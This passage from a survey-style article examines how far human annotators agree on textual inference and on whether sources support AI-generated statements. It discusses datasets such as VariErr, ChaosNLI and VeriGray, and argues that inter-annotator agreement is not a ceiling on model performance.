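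The 61% probably overstates how often people reason differently. The annotators were justifying a label they had been given, so their explanations don't show why anyone would have chosen it. Some of the types also differ only slightly. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as a comparison of word meanings, while an explanation that nobody can be both tall and short counts as a logical conflict, though few people would call those different reasons. Some long explanations were split into parts, so one explanation could be assigned two types.

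*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight types of reason to LiveNLI and VariErr, where annotators explained their own labels rather than justifying a given one. When all four annotators compared in each dataset chose the same label, two of them gave the same type of reason 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr. When the four used all three labels, the figures were 54% and 50%. So people often give different types of reason for the same label and the same type for different labels.

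In one pair that appears in both datasets, the premise describes an author who began with a set of hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't indicate whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both annotators cite missing information, which supports neutral rather than contradiction. The second annotator may have understood the sentences but misused the label.

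The annotators also had different habits. In VariErr, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60% across annotators. One LiveNLI annotator appealed to everyday expectations about the world in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. These habits may account for some of the disagreement, though eight people are too few to show how common each habit is.

### Annotators judge their own reasons

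Asking annotators to explain their labels makes it possible to test whether a label was an error, because the annotator can later reread the explanation and reject it. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build a dataset of 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. The four annotators were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics.

In the first round, the four annotators worked alone and chose one or more labels for each pair, with a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 explanations. In the second round, which began at least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for a pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They also judged their own explanations, which they may have recognised. Together they made 7,732 judgments.

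An explanation was self-validated if its author approved it in the second round. It was peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators approved it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it approved their own explanation for it.

One pair concerns newspaper preprints, which are advertising inserts. According to the premise, their price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." In the first round, the four annotators chose all three labels:

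| Label | Author | Explanation, in short | Approved in round two by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Nobody |
| Neutral | Annotator 1 | The premise gives a low price, not a high one | All four |
| Neutral | Annotator 3 | The premise gives no maximum price | All four |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | The premise mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Annotators 3 and 4 |

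Every annotator, including Annotator 4, rejected the entailment label, so it was a clear error. Annotator 2, who had chosen contradiction, withdrew it, but two of the other three annotators approved the explanation for it. Contradiction is therefore an error if we go by Annotator 2's judgment, which leaves neutral as the only correct label, but both labels are correct if we go by the majority of the other annotators.

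Annotators can also stand by a label that their peers reject. One premise says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose contradiction, reasoning that "savor" means to understand, but later withdrew the label. Another chose entailment, reasoning that savoring something implies delight. That annotator stood by the explanation, but only one of the other three accepted it. If an annotation error is a label that its own annotator would take back, only the contradiction label was an error.

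Across the dataset, both kinds of validation reduced the number of labels and raised agreement:

| Labels kept | Distinct labels | Labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Peer validation is bound to raise alpha, because it removes the labels that most other annotators reject. The rise to 0.50 after self-validation is better evidence of error, because it depends on annotators changing their minds about their own labels. But an annotator who had just read three opposing explanations may have given in to the majority without having made a mistake, and others may have defended a bad label out of pride or habit.

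Weber-Genzel and colleagues report errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6%. This figure must count pairs with a withdrawn explanation, not pairs with a wrong label. The study defines a label as an error only if everyone who chose it stopped supporting it. That happened to 129 labels (878 − 749), so at most 129 pairs, or 26%, can contain an error. In the rest of the 188, an annotator must have withdrawn an explanation, but the label survived because another annotator stood by their own explanation for it.

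Most disputed pairs contained no error in this sense. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, analysed 498 of the pairs, of which 333 had more than one label in the first round. At least one label was an error in 117 of these (35%), while in the rest at least one person still stood by each label.

The number of surplus labels gives another estimate. The 500 pairs received 878 labels, so disagreement and multiple choices added 378 beyond one per pair. Authors withdrew at most 34% of these, and peers rejected at most 62%. The lower figure is the better estimate of error, since peers also rejected readings that their authors still held after a month and after seeing the alternatives. Preference data, in which people choose between two AI answers, look similar. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets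 in which fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were purely errors.

Error probably accounts for a larger share of disagreement in ordinary pairs than in the VariErr pairs, which people had already disagreed about. Easy pairs leave little room for valid disagreement, but anyone can misread them, as even the workers screened by Nie and colleagues sometimes did.

Errors are hard to identify without asking the people who gave the labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them, expecting rare labels to be wrong more often. Of the 100 rarest, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Each of the other 65 was still defended by at least one person who had given it. A ranking by GPT-4 had 46 errors in its top 100 and one based on peers' approval had 47, but GPT-4 and the peers had also seen the explanations given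 for the labels.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with four language models, which wrote explanations for every possible label of the same 500 pairs and then scored how well each explanation supported its label. Three of the models produced explanations for all three labels on every pair, whereas people had used 1.76 labels per pair on average. After the models discarded their weaker explanations, their labels came closer to the ChaosNLI votes. Removing the labels that models had flagged as errors also improved a classifier's training more than removing those that people had flagged. This suggests that the VariErr error labels are imperfect, but it doesn't show that models are better at recognising mistakes. The classifier was meant to match the spread of votes in a crowd, and a label can be common in a crowd even if the annotators who chose it would withdraw it.

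### Do the pairs or the people vary more?

If most of the disagreement is valid, it could still come from two places. Some pairs may be hard for everybody, or some people may consistently interpret sentences differently from others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use the second round of VariErr to compare these explanations. They model the chance that a judge approves another annotator's explanation, or their own:

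log-odds of approval = α + labeler + judge + item + labeler–judge pair

The constant α sets the average rate of approval. The labeler term is higher for people whose explanations win approval easily, and the judge term is higher for people who approve easily. The item term is higher for premise–hypothesis pairs whose explanations tend to satisfy everyone. The last term is higher when a particular judge approves a particular labeler's explanations more often than the other terms predict.

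The model estimates how widely each term varies. If each item has one true label and some items are harder than others, the item term should vary most. If people hold stable interpretations of their own, Chew and colleagues expect the labeler and labeler–judge terms to vary much more than the item term. The chance of approval is about 91% when every term is at its average. The last column shows how far that chance falls when one term is a standard deviation lower.

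| Term | Standard deviation | Share of the four variances | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 49% | 76% |
| Item | 0.97 | 40% | 78% |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.48 | 10% | 86% |
| Labeler | 0.13 | 1% | 89% |

Chew and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that VariErr fits the theory of individual interpretations better than the theory of a single truth. By their own test, the labeler and labeler–judge terms should have varied much more than the item term, but together they have about a quarter of its variance. The judge term does vary more, but it measures how strict judges are. Two judges can understand a sentence the same way and still disagree about how good a one-sentence explanation has to be.

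Four annotators are also too few to compare the terms reliably. Even if the model had measured each judge's strictness perfectly, a standard deviation of 1.08 among four people would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 4 in the wider population, so we can't conclude from the study that judges vary more than items. In the labeler–judge term, 4 of the 16 pairs consist of a person judging their own explanations. If people tend to favor their own reasoning, the model will count that as a special affinity between annotators.

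A second analysis measures how often each of the four labelers changed their mind. It counts a label as wrong if the labeler rejected their own explanation for it in the second round. Labelers varied far more than items on this measure, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.05. This seems to favor individual interpretation more strongly, but it doesn't show how often labelers disagreed with each other. When Chew and colleagues instead compared labels with the one whose explanations had won the most approvals, items varied more than labelers, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30.

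They also found that annotators were less likely to withdraw their own labels on ambiguous items, and took this as a sign that people find their own readings of such items coherent. The finding is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if two or more labels each had an explanation that at least one annotator had approved. An annotator could therefore make an item ambiguous by standing by an unusual label.

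Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are hard to separate with so few annotators, and that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training. The safest reading of their results is that some items are harder for everyone and some judges are stricter than others, while affinities between particular people contribute less. A better test would need many more annotators, each labeling the same items twice without seeing anyone else's reasons.

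### Negation, quantifiers and the difficulty of a pair

Logic may help explain why some items are more divisive than others. Words such as "not", "every" and "most" change which inferences a sentence supports, and people may lose track of them. If "Some dogs bark" is true, it stays true when the broader word "animals" replaces "dogs". Logicians call the position of "dogs" in this sentence upward monotone. "No dogs bark" works in the opposite direction, since it implies that no puppies bark but not that no animals do.

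Choi tested whether such words explain disagreement in the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs of ChaosNLI. A program found words that reverse or block the ordinary upward inference in 555 hypotheses and classed the other 2,558 as upward. People disagreed somewhat more about the pairs with these words. A random pair from this group has higher entropy than a random pair from the other group about 64% of the time. Much of this gap arises because such words are more common in MultiNLI, where people disagree more anyway. After adjusting for dataset, the gap was only about 0.04 bits. A hand check of 300 hypotheses also found enough program errors that they could, in the worst case, account for most of the effect.

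Logical structure is a poor predictor of which pairs people will disagree about. Monotonicity classes explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy. A model with 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained 5%. When Choi used these features to guess which of two pairs was in the more divisive half of the dataset, about 61% of the guesses were right, compared with 50% by chance.

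These figures have two main limits. ChaosNLI contains few pairs on which everyone agrees, which leaves less variation for any feature to explain. The program also works from a list of words and ignores conditionals and comparisons, so a more thorough analysis of sentence structure might explain more.

Logical words did not clearly lead to more mistakes either. Among the VariErr pairs with more than one label, 40% of those with logical words contained an error, compared with 33% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Annotators cited logical conflicts about equally often in both groups, and about half of the pairs in each group had at least one explanation that relied on world knowledge or on what the writer probably meant.

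## Do people agree on whether a source supports an AI's statement?

Checking an AI's summary, answer or citation is harder than labeling a pair from SNLI or MultiNLI, for several reasons.

The source may be long. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, asked people to check claims against nine or ten news articles at a time. One sentence can be enough to support the claim that India had overtaken China in population by 2021, but a checker who finds no such sentence has to read all the articles before rejecting it.

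A statement may also have several parts. "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" describes two purchases and gives a reason for them. Suppose two documents each mention a different purchase, and a third describes the company's acquisitions that year as focused on healthcare. Metropolitansky and Larson hold that the three together support the sentence. A stricter reader could object that the company might still have bought one of the startups for another reason.

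Readers sometimes need outside knowledge to judge whether a source supports a statement. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he had six by 1986. An AI's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, so to them the article supports the summary, but other readers can't tell whether it does.

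Wording can be vague too. If one article reports that India has more people than China and another reports that China has more land, the articles either support or refute "India is larger than China", depending on what "larger" means.

### Claims and citations

Metropolitansky and Larson needed human labels to test VeriTrail, a method for tracing where unsupported statements enter a long chain of AI-written text. An AI system had answered 20 questions about the news, and a program split its answers into 560 claims. One of the two researchers and four freelancers who had passed a 42-claim test labelled the claims. A claim counted as supported if the articles stated or strongly implied it.

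Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. Annotators could mark a label as uncertain. Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody did, and 0.38 on the rest. So annotators can partly tell which claims are open to dispute, but they also disagree about some claims that none of them marked as uncertain.

When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they traced some disagreements to errors and others to reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. They don't report how many of each they found. The majority's label was final for 81% of the claims. The researcher chose the label for the rest because the evidence lay in articles the freelancers hadn't seen, there was no majority, or the freelancers had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions.

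Source length is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson compare their results with those of AmbiFC, an earlier fact-checking dataset whose passages have at most 20 sentences. AmbiFC's alpha was 0.55 where annotators felt certain and 0.21 where they did not. Agreement was lower in both cases than in Metropolitansky and Larson's study, where annotators had ten articles to read.

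Checking a citation also means deciding whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human and GPT-4o judgments of citations in 45 sets of AI answers on 36 topics. The answers came from an evaluation of systems that answer questions using retrieved passages. When people judged from scratch, their label matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. Most mismatches involved the middle label, partial support. Agreement rose to 72% when people edited GPT-4o's labels instead, but some of them may have left debatable labels unchanged.

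A different person then judged the disputed citations and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original annotator. This suggests that some of the original labels were mistakes, and the study also found that people sometimes read passages carelessly. But the second judgments don't show that GPT-4o's label was the only defensible one, particularly for partial support, where two careful readers can set different thresholds.

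### Outside knowledge and ambiguity

Annotators who must choose between "supported" and "unsupported" have no good way to label the green jacket example. Ding and colleagues therefore added categories for such cases and used them to build VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from AI summaries. In the table, D is the source document and s is a sentence from the summary.

| Category | Definition | Share of sentences |
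|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D entails s and states every part of it in equivalent words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D entails s but leaves some part of it unstated | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and outside knowledge together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, but even with outside knowledge does not entail it | 12% |
| Contradicting | D entails that s is false | About 3% |
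| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different categories | Under 1% |

A few remaining sentences state no facts, such as an offer to provide more information.

How faithful a model appears depends heavily on how annotators treat outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues classed 6% of GPT-5's sentences as fabricated or contradicting, and another 16% as out-dependent or ambiguous. If one annotator accepted everything in the second group and another, equally careful, rejected it all, the first would call 6% of the sentences unfaithful and the second would call 22% unfaithful.

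It is less clear whether the new categories make people agree. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences and had to cite a web page for every out-dependent one. But the second annotator reviewed the first one's labels instead of labelling from scratch, so Ding and colleagues report no agreement coefficient. Five language models then checked the labels for errors, and another researcher corrected dozens more.

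The definitions also leave room for judgment. Knowledge of language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so an annotator has to decide whether "wearing the green jacket" is an expression for winning the Masters or a fact about golf. Annotators also have to decide how plausible a second reading must be for a case to count as ambiguous. In one source, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. The annotators of an earlier benchmark had all rejected the summary. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because "its" can be read in more than one way, though most people would surely take it to mean Turkey's.

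Another benchmark defines ambiguity much more broadly. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call a summary sentence ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations in light of the source that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. In one news summary, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that she spoke after Brexit, which the source supports, or that Trump had commented on Brexit, which it doesn't.

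Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from TofuEval MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries. The linguists chose from 16 types of ambiguity, including vague words, sentences with two possible structures, and inferences that the reader can't trace to the source. Two experts then reviewed both linguists' answers and made the final decision, judging 131 sentences (17%) to be ambiguous.

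Cohen's kappa for agreement on whether a sentence is ambiguous, rather than on whether the source supports it, was about 0.40 before the experts were involved and about 0.73 afterwards. If each linguist flagged about 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, a kappa of 0.40 means only half of the sentences flagged by one were also flagged by the other. At 0.73, the overlap is nearly four-fifths. But the experts had seen the linguists' answers, so the higher figure doesn't show that people working alone would notice the same ambiguities.

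The gap between 17% here and under 1% in VeriGray comes mostly from different definitions. Roughly a third of the 131 sentences involve a fact taken out of context or a blend of several facts, and another 29% involve unstated reasoning, which VeriGray would often class as implicitly supported or out-dependent. Only 29% are ambiguous because of what the words mean. That is about 5% of all the sentences, which is still more than in VeriGray. The remaining difference may come from the material, since people speak less precisely in meetings than they write in articles.

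When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, models' faithfulness judgments matched the human labels better in every setting they tried. So some of the apparent errors of automatic checkers are on sentences that people could reasonably label either way.

### Whole summaries and single sentences

Many benchmarks give each summary just one label. In principle, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

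On four benchmarks, five language models labelled each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. If a summary has three sentences and one is unsupported, the mean of its labels is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. The minimum matches the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. If annotators apply that rule and the models are accurate enough, the annotators' labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. On HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, they correlated better with the mean for all five models. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, they correlated better with the mean for three of the five.

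These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. HaluEval consists of 10,000 reference summaries, all labelled faithful, and 10,000 counterparts with errors added. Its labels are based on how the texts were produced, so they can't show how annotators would judge them.

AggreFact-Other has different problems. The minimum and the mean can be told apart only on summaries that mix supported and unsupported sentences, and in a manual check just 4% of the sampled summaries did. More than half of the sampled sentences were fragments that nobody could label, which left 28 sentences for measuring the models' accuracy. For all five models, the human labels also correlated better with the maximum than with the minimum. Annotators are unlikely to follow a maximum rule, under which one supported sentence would make a whole summary faithful. More likely, the models wrongly rejected some sentences,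 since one wrong rejection is enough to change the minimum.

The manual reviews are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 7% in DiverSumm. A reviewer checked the sentences that all five models had rejected and confirmed that 10 of 13 were unsupported in AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm.

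The same thing happens within sentences. In TofuEval and the MSumBench dataset, people had labelled each summary sentence separately. A language model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the five models checked these against the source. All five rejected at least one claim in 14% of the sentences that people had accepted in TofuEval, and in 10% of those in MSumBench. A reviewer checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. At those rates, about one in twenty accepted sentences contains an error, though the samples are so small that the true share could easily be half or double that.

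Some of the confirmed errors are plain oversights, such as a resolution numbered 20-0386 when the source has 21-0386. Others depend on how much a reader is willing to infer. One summary says a resolution passed with unanimous support, but in the source someone announces only that "the ayes have it". An annotator may have missed the problem, or noticed it and decided it was too small to matter. The final label is the same either way, so these data show that errors get past annotators, but not that annotators knowingly accept them.

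Labelling every sentence separately avoids this but introduces a different distortion. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two people first labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The whole answer then received the strictest label of any of its sentences. If this process wrongly rejected 5% of supported sentences, and the errors were independent, an answer made up of five supported sentences would have a 23% chance of counting as unfaithful (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226). So a model can score better or worse depending on whether people label whole answers or individual sentences, even if they are equally careful.

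The same benchmark also dropped annotators who performed poorly according to a statistical model. That model assumes every item has a single true label, so it may penalise a careful reader who often takes a minority view.

### Support and truth

A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it, as with Kevin O'Malley, whose job the summary gave correctly although the article never mentioned it. Sources can also be wrong, so a statement can be false even with the source's full support. Researchers often call both failures "hallucination", and two people who use the word differently will disagree even when they read a statement the same way.

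Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters when a program compares a model's answer with a short reference answer. They define two criteria:

- Support: an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- Truth: an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

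Suppose the question is what color a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the support criterion, because the reference doesn't mention cerulean, but it passes the truth criterion. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" fails both, because the date is wrong.

One annotator applied the truth criterion to 900 answers that three small language models gave to questions from three datasets. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90% of those (kappa = 0.81).

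Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models label the same answers. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. When the prompt asked whether the answer was true, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. On one set of 300 answers, GPT-5.4 made 144 errors with the support prompt, all on answers the annotator had accepted. It made these errors because it was answering a different question from the annotator, not because it was less capable with that prompt.

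Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.74 on support and 0.71 to 0.76 on truth. It may have been judging truth in both cases, even though the support prompt told it not to use outside knowledge. If so, its high agreement with people would have misled a developer who wanted to measure support.

In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, making the support prompt longer and more structured did not improve the results, and shortening the truth prompt did not worsen them. The difference between the prompts therefore came from the criterion, not the amount of instruction. However, nobody labelled the answers by the support criterion, so the study can't show whether people agree more about truth or about support.

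### Why some studies find almost perfect agreement

Agreement was much higher in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition for detecting hallucinations in Arabic, than in *VeriTrail*, where alpha was 0.49. One of the competition's two datasets has 827 questions, each answered by 17 language models. Two people labelled all 14,059 answers, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In the other dataset, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.80 for the exact type of hallucination.

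The annotators compared each answer with a verified answer and the evidence for it. A person checking a summary usually lacks this help. One question was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model replied "In the year 1945." The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus, so the reply counts as a hallucination. Without that information, an annotator would have to notice that the question names the wrong university.

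A fixed protocol also settled some borderline cases in advance. For example, it classified an invented claim stated as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer that admitted doubt as an ordinary error. The questions had passed a filter for clarity. However, these annotators were mostly judging whether statements were true, not whether a long document supported them.

People can also agree closely about whether a source supports a statement. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people independently scored 50 AI answers from 0 to 1 according to how many of their claims the retrieved passages supported. They used the same written rubric, and their scores were within 0.2 of each other for 96% of the answers. When the scores were reduced to two categories, kappa was 0.93, which means the two people put only one or two of the 50 answers in different categories. We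 can infer little from this about how often two other people would agree on harder material.

| Study | What annotators judged | What they compared it with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues, first dataset | Whether an answer contains a hallucination | A verified answer and evidence | κ = 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* | How much of an answer has support | Retrieved passages | κ = 0.93 |
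| Valjakka and colleagues | Whether an answer is true | A short reference answer and, if needed, the web | κ = 0.81 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Whether a claim has support | Nine or ten news articles | α = 0.49 |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Whether a summary sentence is ambiguous | The source of the summary | κ = 0.40, or 0.73 after expert review |

Annotators tend to agree more when they have a verified answer, clear questions and rules for borderline cases, and less when they have to find the evidence themselves and decide how strongly it implies the claim. But the studies differ in several of these ways at once, so they can't show which one matters most. The choice of material probably affects agreement too. Metropolitansky and Larson used news questions that different articles answered from different perspectives, which makes disagreement more likely.

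The coefficients are also hard to compare, because the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa or alpha when one label is much more common than the other.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports an extremely low Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 for people's ratings of 100 answers from a working question-answering system. They rated the answers for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.78. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation in the ratings rather than to genuine disagreement.

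Suppose two people each find fault with 5 of 100 answers. If they pick the same five, alpha is 1, however rare the faults are. If they pick different ones, they still agree on 90 answers, but alpha is −0.05. An alpha near zero therefore means the raters hardly agreed on which answers were worse. They did agree that nearly all the answers were good, so their ratings are reliable for estimating the system's average quality, but not for finding its unfaithful answers.

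Converting the coefficients into rates of disagreement makes the comparison a little fairer. About 74% of the claims in *VeriTrail* had the final label "supported". With two labels in those proportions, an alpha of 0.49 means that two annotators differ on roughly 20% of claims. The rate is 10% for Valjakka and colleagues and at most 3% for the first dataset of Alansari and colleagues, so the coefficients alone do not explain the gap between the studies. To measure how much of the gap comes from having a verified answer, researchers would need the same people to judge the same statements with and without one.

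## In what sense does disagreement limit an oversight signal?

An automatic checker can score above 80% even if two annotators differ on roughly 20% of claims, as in *VeriTrail*. Researchers often assume otherwise and call the rate of agreement between people a "ceiling" on what a model can achieve. How far a checker can exceed that rate depends on whether its developer compares it with one person's labels, the majority's labels or the facts.

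### Four meanings of "ceiling"

Imagine that everyone in some population of raters labels every item in a test set. Let p_ik be the share of them who give label k to item i. Two people picked at random both choose label k with probability p_ik × p_ik, so their expected agreement over N items is

A = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik²

A model that has to match the label of one random person does best by always giving the most popular label. Its expected score is then

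B = (1/N) Σ_i max_k p_ik

If the developer instead compares the model with the population's majority label, the model could in principle score 100% by learning the most popular label for every item. The items may also concern a fact that doesn't depend on the raters, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Because the raters may be wrong, the share who choose each label doesn't determine the model's accuracy about that fact, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

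Suppose that 70% of the items in a test set are easy, 20% are harder and 10% divide people almost evenly:

| Share of items | How people split | Two people agree | Best score against one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95 / 4 / 1 | 90.4% | 95% |
| 20% | 70 / 25 / 5 | 55.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 50 / 45 / 5 | 45.5% | 50% |
| All items | | 78.9% | 85.5% |

Two people agree on an item's label 78.9% of the time. A predictor that always gives the label most people chose for an item matches a single person's label 85.5% of the time and the majority's label 100% of the time. If each item has a correct label, and the majority is wrong about the most divisive tenth of items but right about the rest, the same predictor is correct 90% of the time.

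The best possible score against one person (B) is never lower than the rate at which people agree (A) and never higher than the square root of A, so a developer who knows only A can still estimate B. For the claims in *VeriTrail*, B lies between 80% and about 89%. αNLI, the task about explaining short stories, allows a more direct estimate. Its items originally had one label each. Nie and colleagues recruited 100 annotators, whose majority label differed from the original on 10.6% of the items. A model that always predicted the new majority label would score 89.4% against the original labels.

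A system can score perfectly against the majority label and still leave many people dissatisfied, since 14.5% of individual judgments in the example go against the majority. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues observe in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) that classifiers for toxic comments and misinformation often score highly on standard measures but are poorly received in practice. Their method separates stable opinions from noise by using how consistent each annotator's own judgments are.

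Suppose 80% of people think a source supports a claim, 20% think it doesn't, and everyone gives the opposite of their real opinion 10% of the time. Then 74% of the labels will be "supported" (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Always answering "supported" gives the best possible score, which is 74% against one person's label and 80% against one person's real opinion.

### Models can exceed the agreement between people

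Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), tried to find where the belief that agreement between annotators is an upper bound on a model's performance came from. They quote six papers that assert it, some by prominent researchers, but none of these cites a source. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. They found 20 systems, in six papers, whose performance exceeded the agreement between annotators. One of these papers was about detecting deception in data from real trials, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance.

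Boguslav and Cohen were looking for such systems, so their results can't show how common those systems are. They argue that the 20 cases are not just noise, because systems scored higher where annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.81). But selecting cases in which one number is higher than another creates a correlation by itself, about 0.5 for two lists of unrelated random numbers. The formulas are a better argument, because they make B higher than A unless, on every item, people either all agree or split evenly among the labels they use.

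Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show this with simulations. In the simplest one, each item has a number x drawn from a bell curve, and each of two simulated annotators labels it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model then learns from the combined training labels.

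The two annotators' average Cohen's kappa with each other was only 0.16, but the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. Both labels are about equally common, so the annotators matched each other on about 58% of the items and the model matched them on about 67%. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one at random.

The model still tended to score higher in simulations where the annotators happened to agree more, which may explain why people came to see agreement as a ceiling. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, for example, hypothesizes that agreement approximates an upper bound for classifiers. In three of its datasets the classifier came close to the annotators' agreement, and in three others a gap remained. This pattern is compatible with a ceiling, but it would also appear if the classifiers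 were not yet good enough to exceed the agreement.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by varying how much the annotators' thresholds differed, how random their choices were, and how much they relied on information the model lacked. They also tested a "noisy" model, which drew its labels at random according to its estimated probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions it lacked information the annotators used, and in seven it was also noisy.

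The annotators' different thresholds made it easier for the model to win, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. But a compromise between two biased annotators is not necessarily nearer the truth.

Language models often pick their answers partly at random, so the noisy model is relevant to them. A model that had learned the exact share of people who chose each label, and drew its answer from those shares, would on average match a random person as often as two people match each other, which is 78.9% of the time in the example. A model can beat that score by always giving the most popular label.

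*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) objects to reading such scores as progress, because a classifier that outscores a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. This can't happen with purely random mistakes, because mistakes in the training labels don't help predict those in the test labels. But a model can learn habits that the annotators share, and if researchers try many models on a small test set, one may score highest by luck.

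### How often five votes find the majority

Nobody knows the population's majority label for certain, so developers estimate it from a few votes. With two possible labels, five raters find the true majority with probability

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

where q is the majority's share of the population. If the population is split 70/30, five raters find the majority 84% of the time. If it is split 55/45, they find it only 59% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Getting it right 95% of the time takes about 270 raters.

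In the worked example, five votes would give the right majority label for 91.7% of items and the wrong one for 6.2%. The other 2.1% would have no majority, because the votes split two, two and one. If the developer drops those items, a perfect predictor of the population's majority would score 93.6% against the five-vote labels. About two-thirds of its apparent mistakes would be on the most divisive tenth of the items.

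The example is invented, but its figures are close to those from real data. In it, 15% of items get exactly three matching votes out of five, and 30% of the resulting labels are wrong. In SNLI and MultiNLI, such narrow majorities made up about 15% and 16% of the development sets, and 25% and 32% of their labels changed when Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes per item. Chance alone could therefore account for most of the changes, though the new crowd may also have differed from the old one. The example also suggests that another 1.6% of all items have wrong labels backed by four or five votes, which Nie and colleagues' selection would have missed.

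### Why averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes

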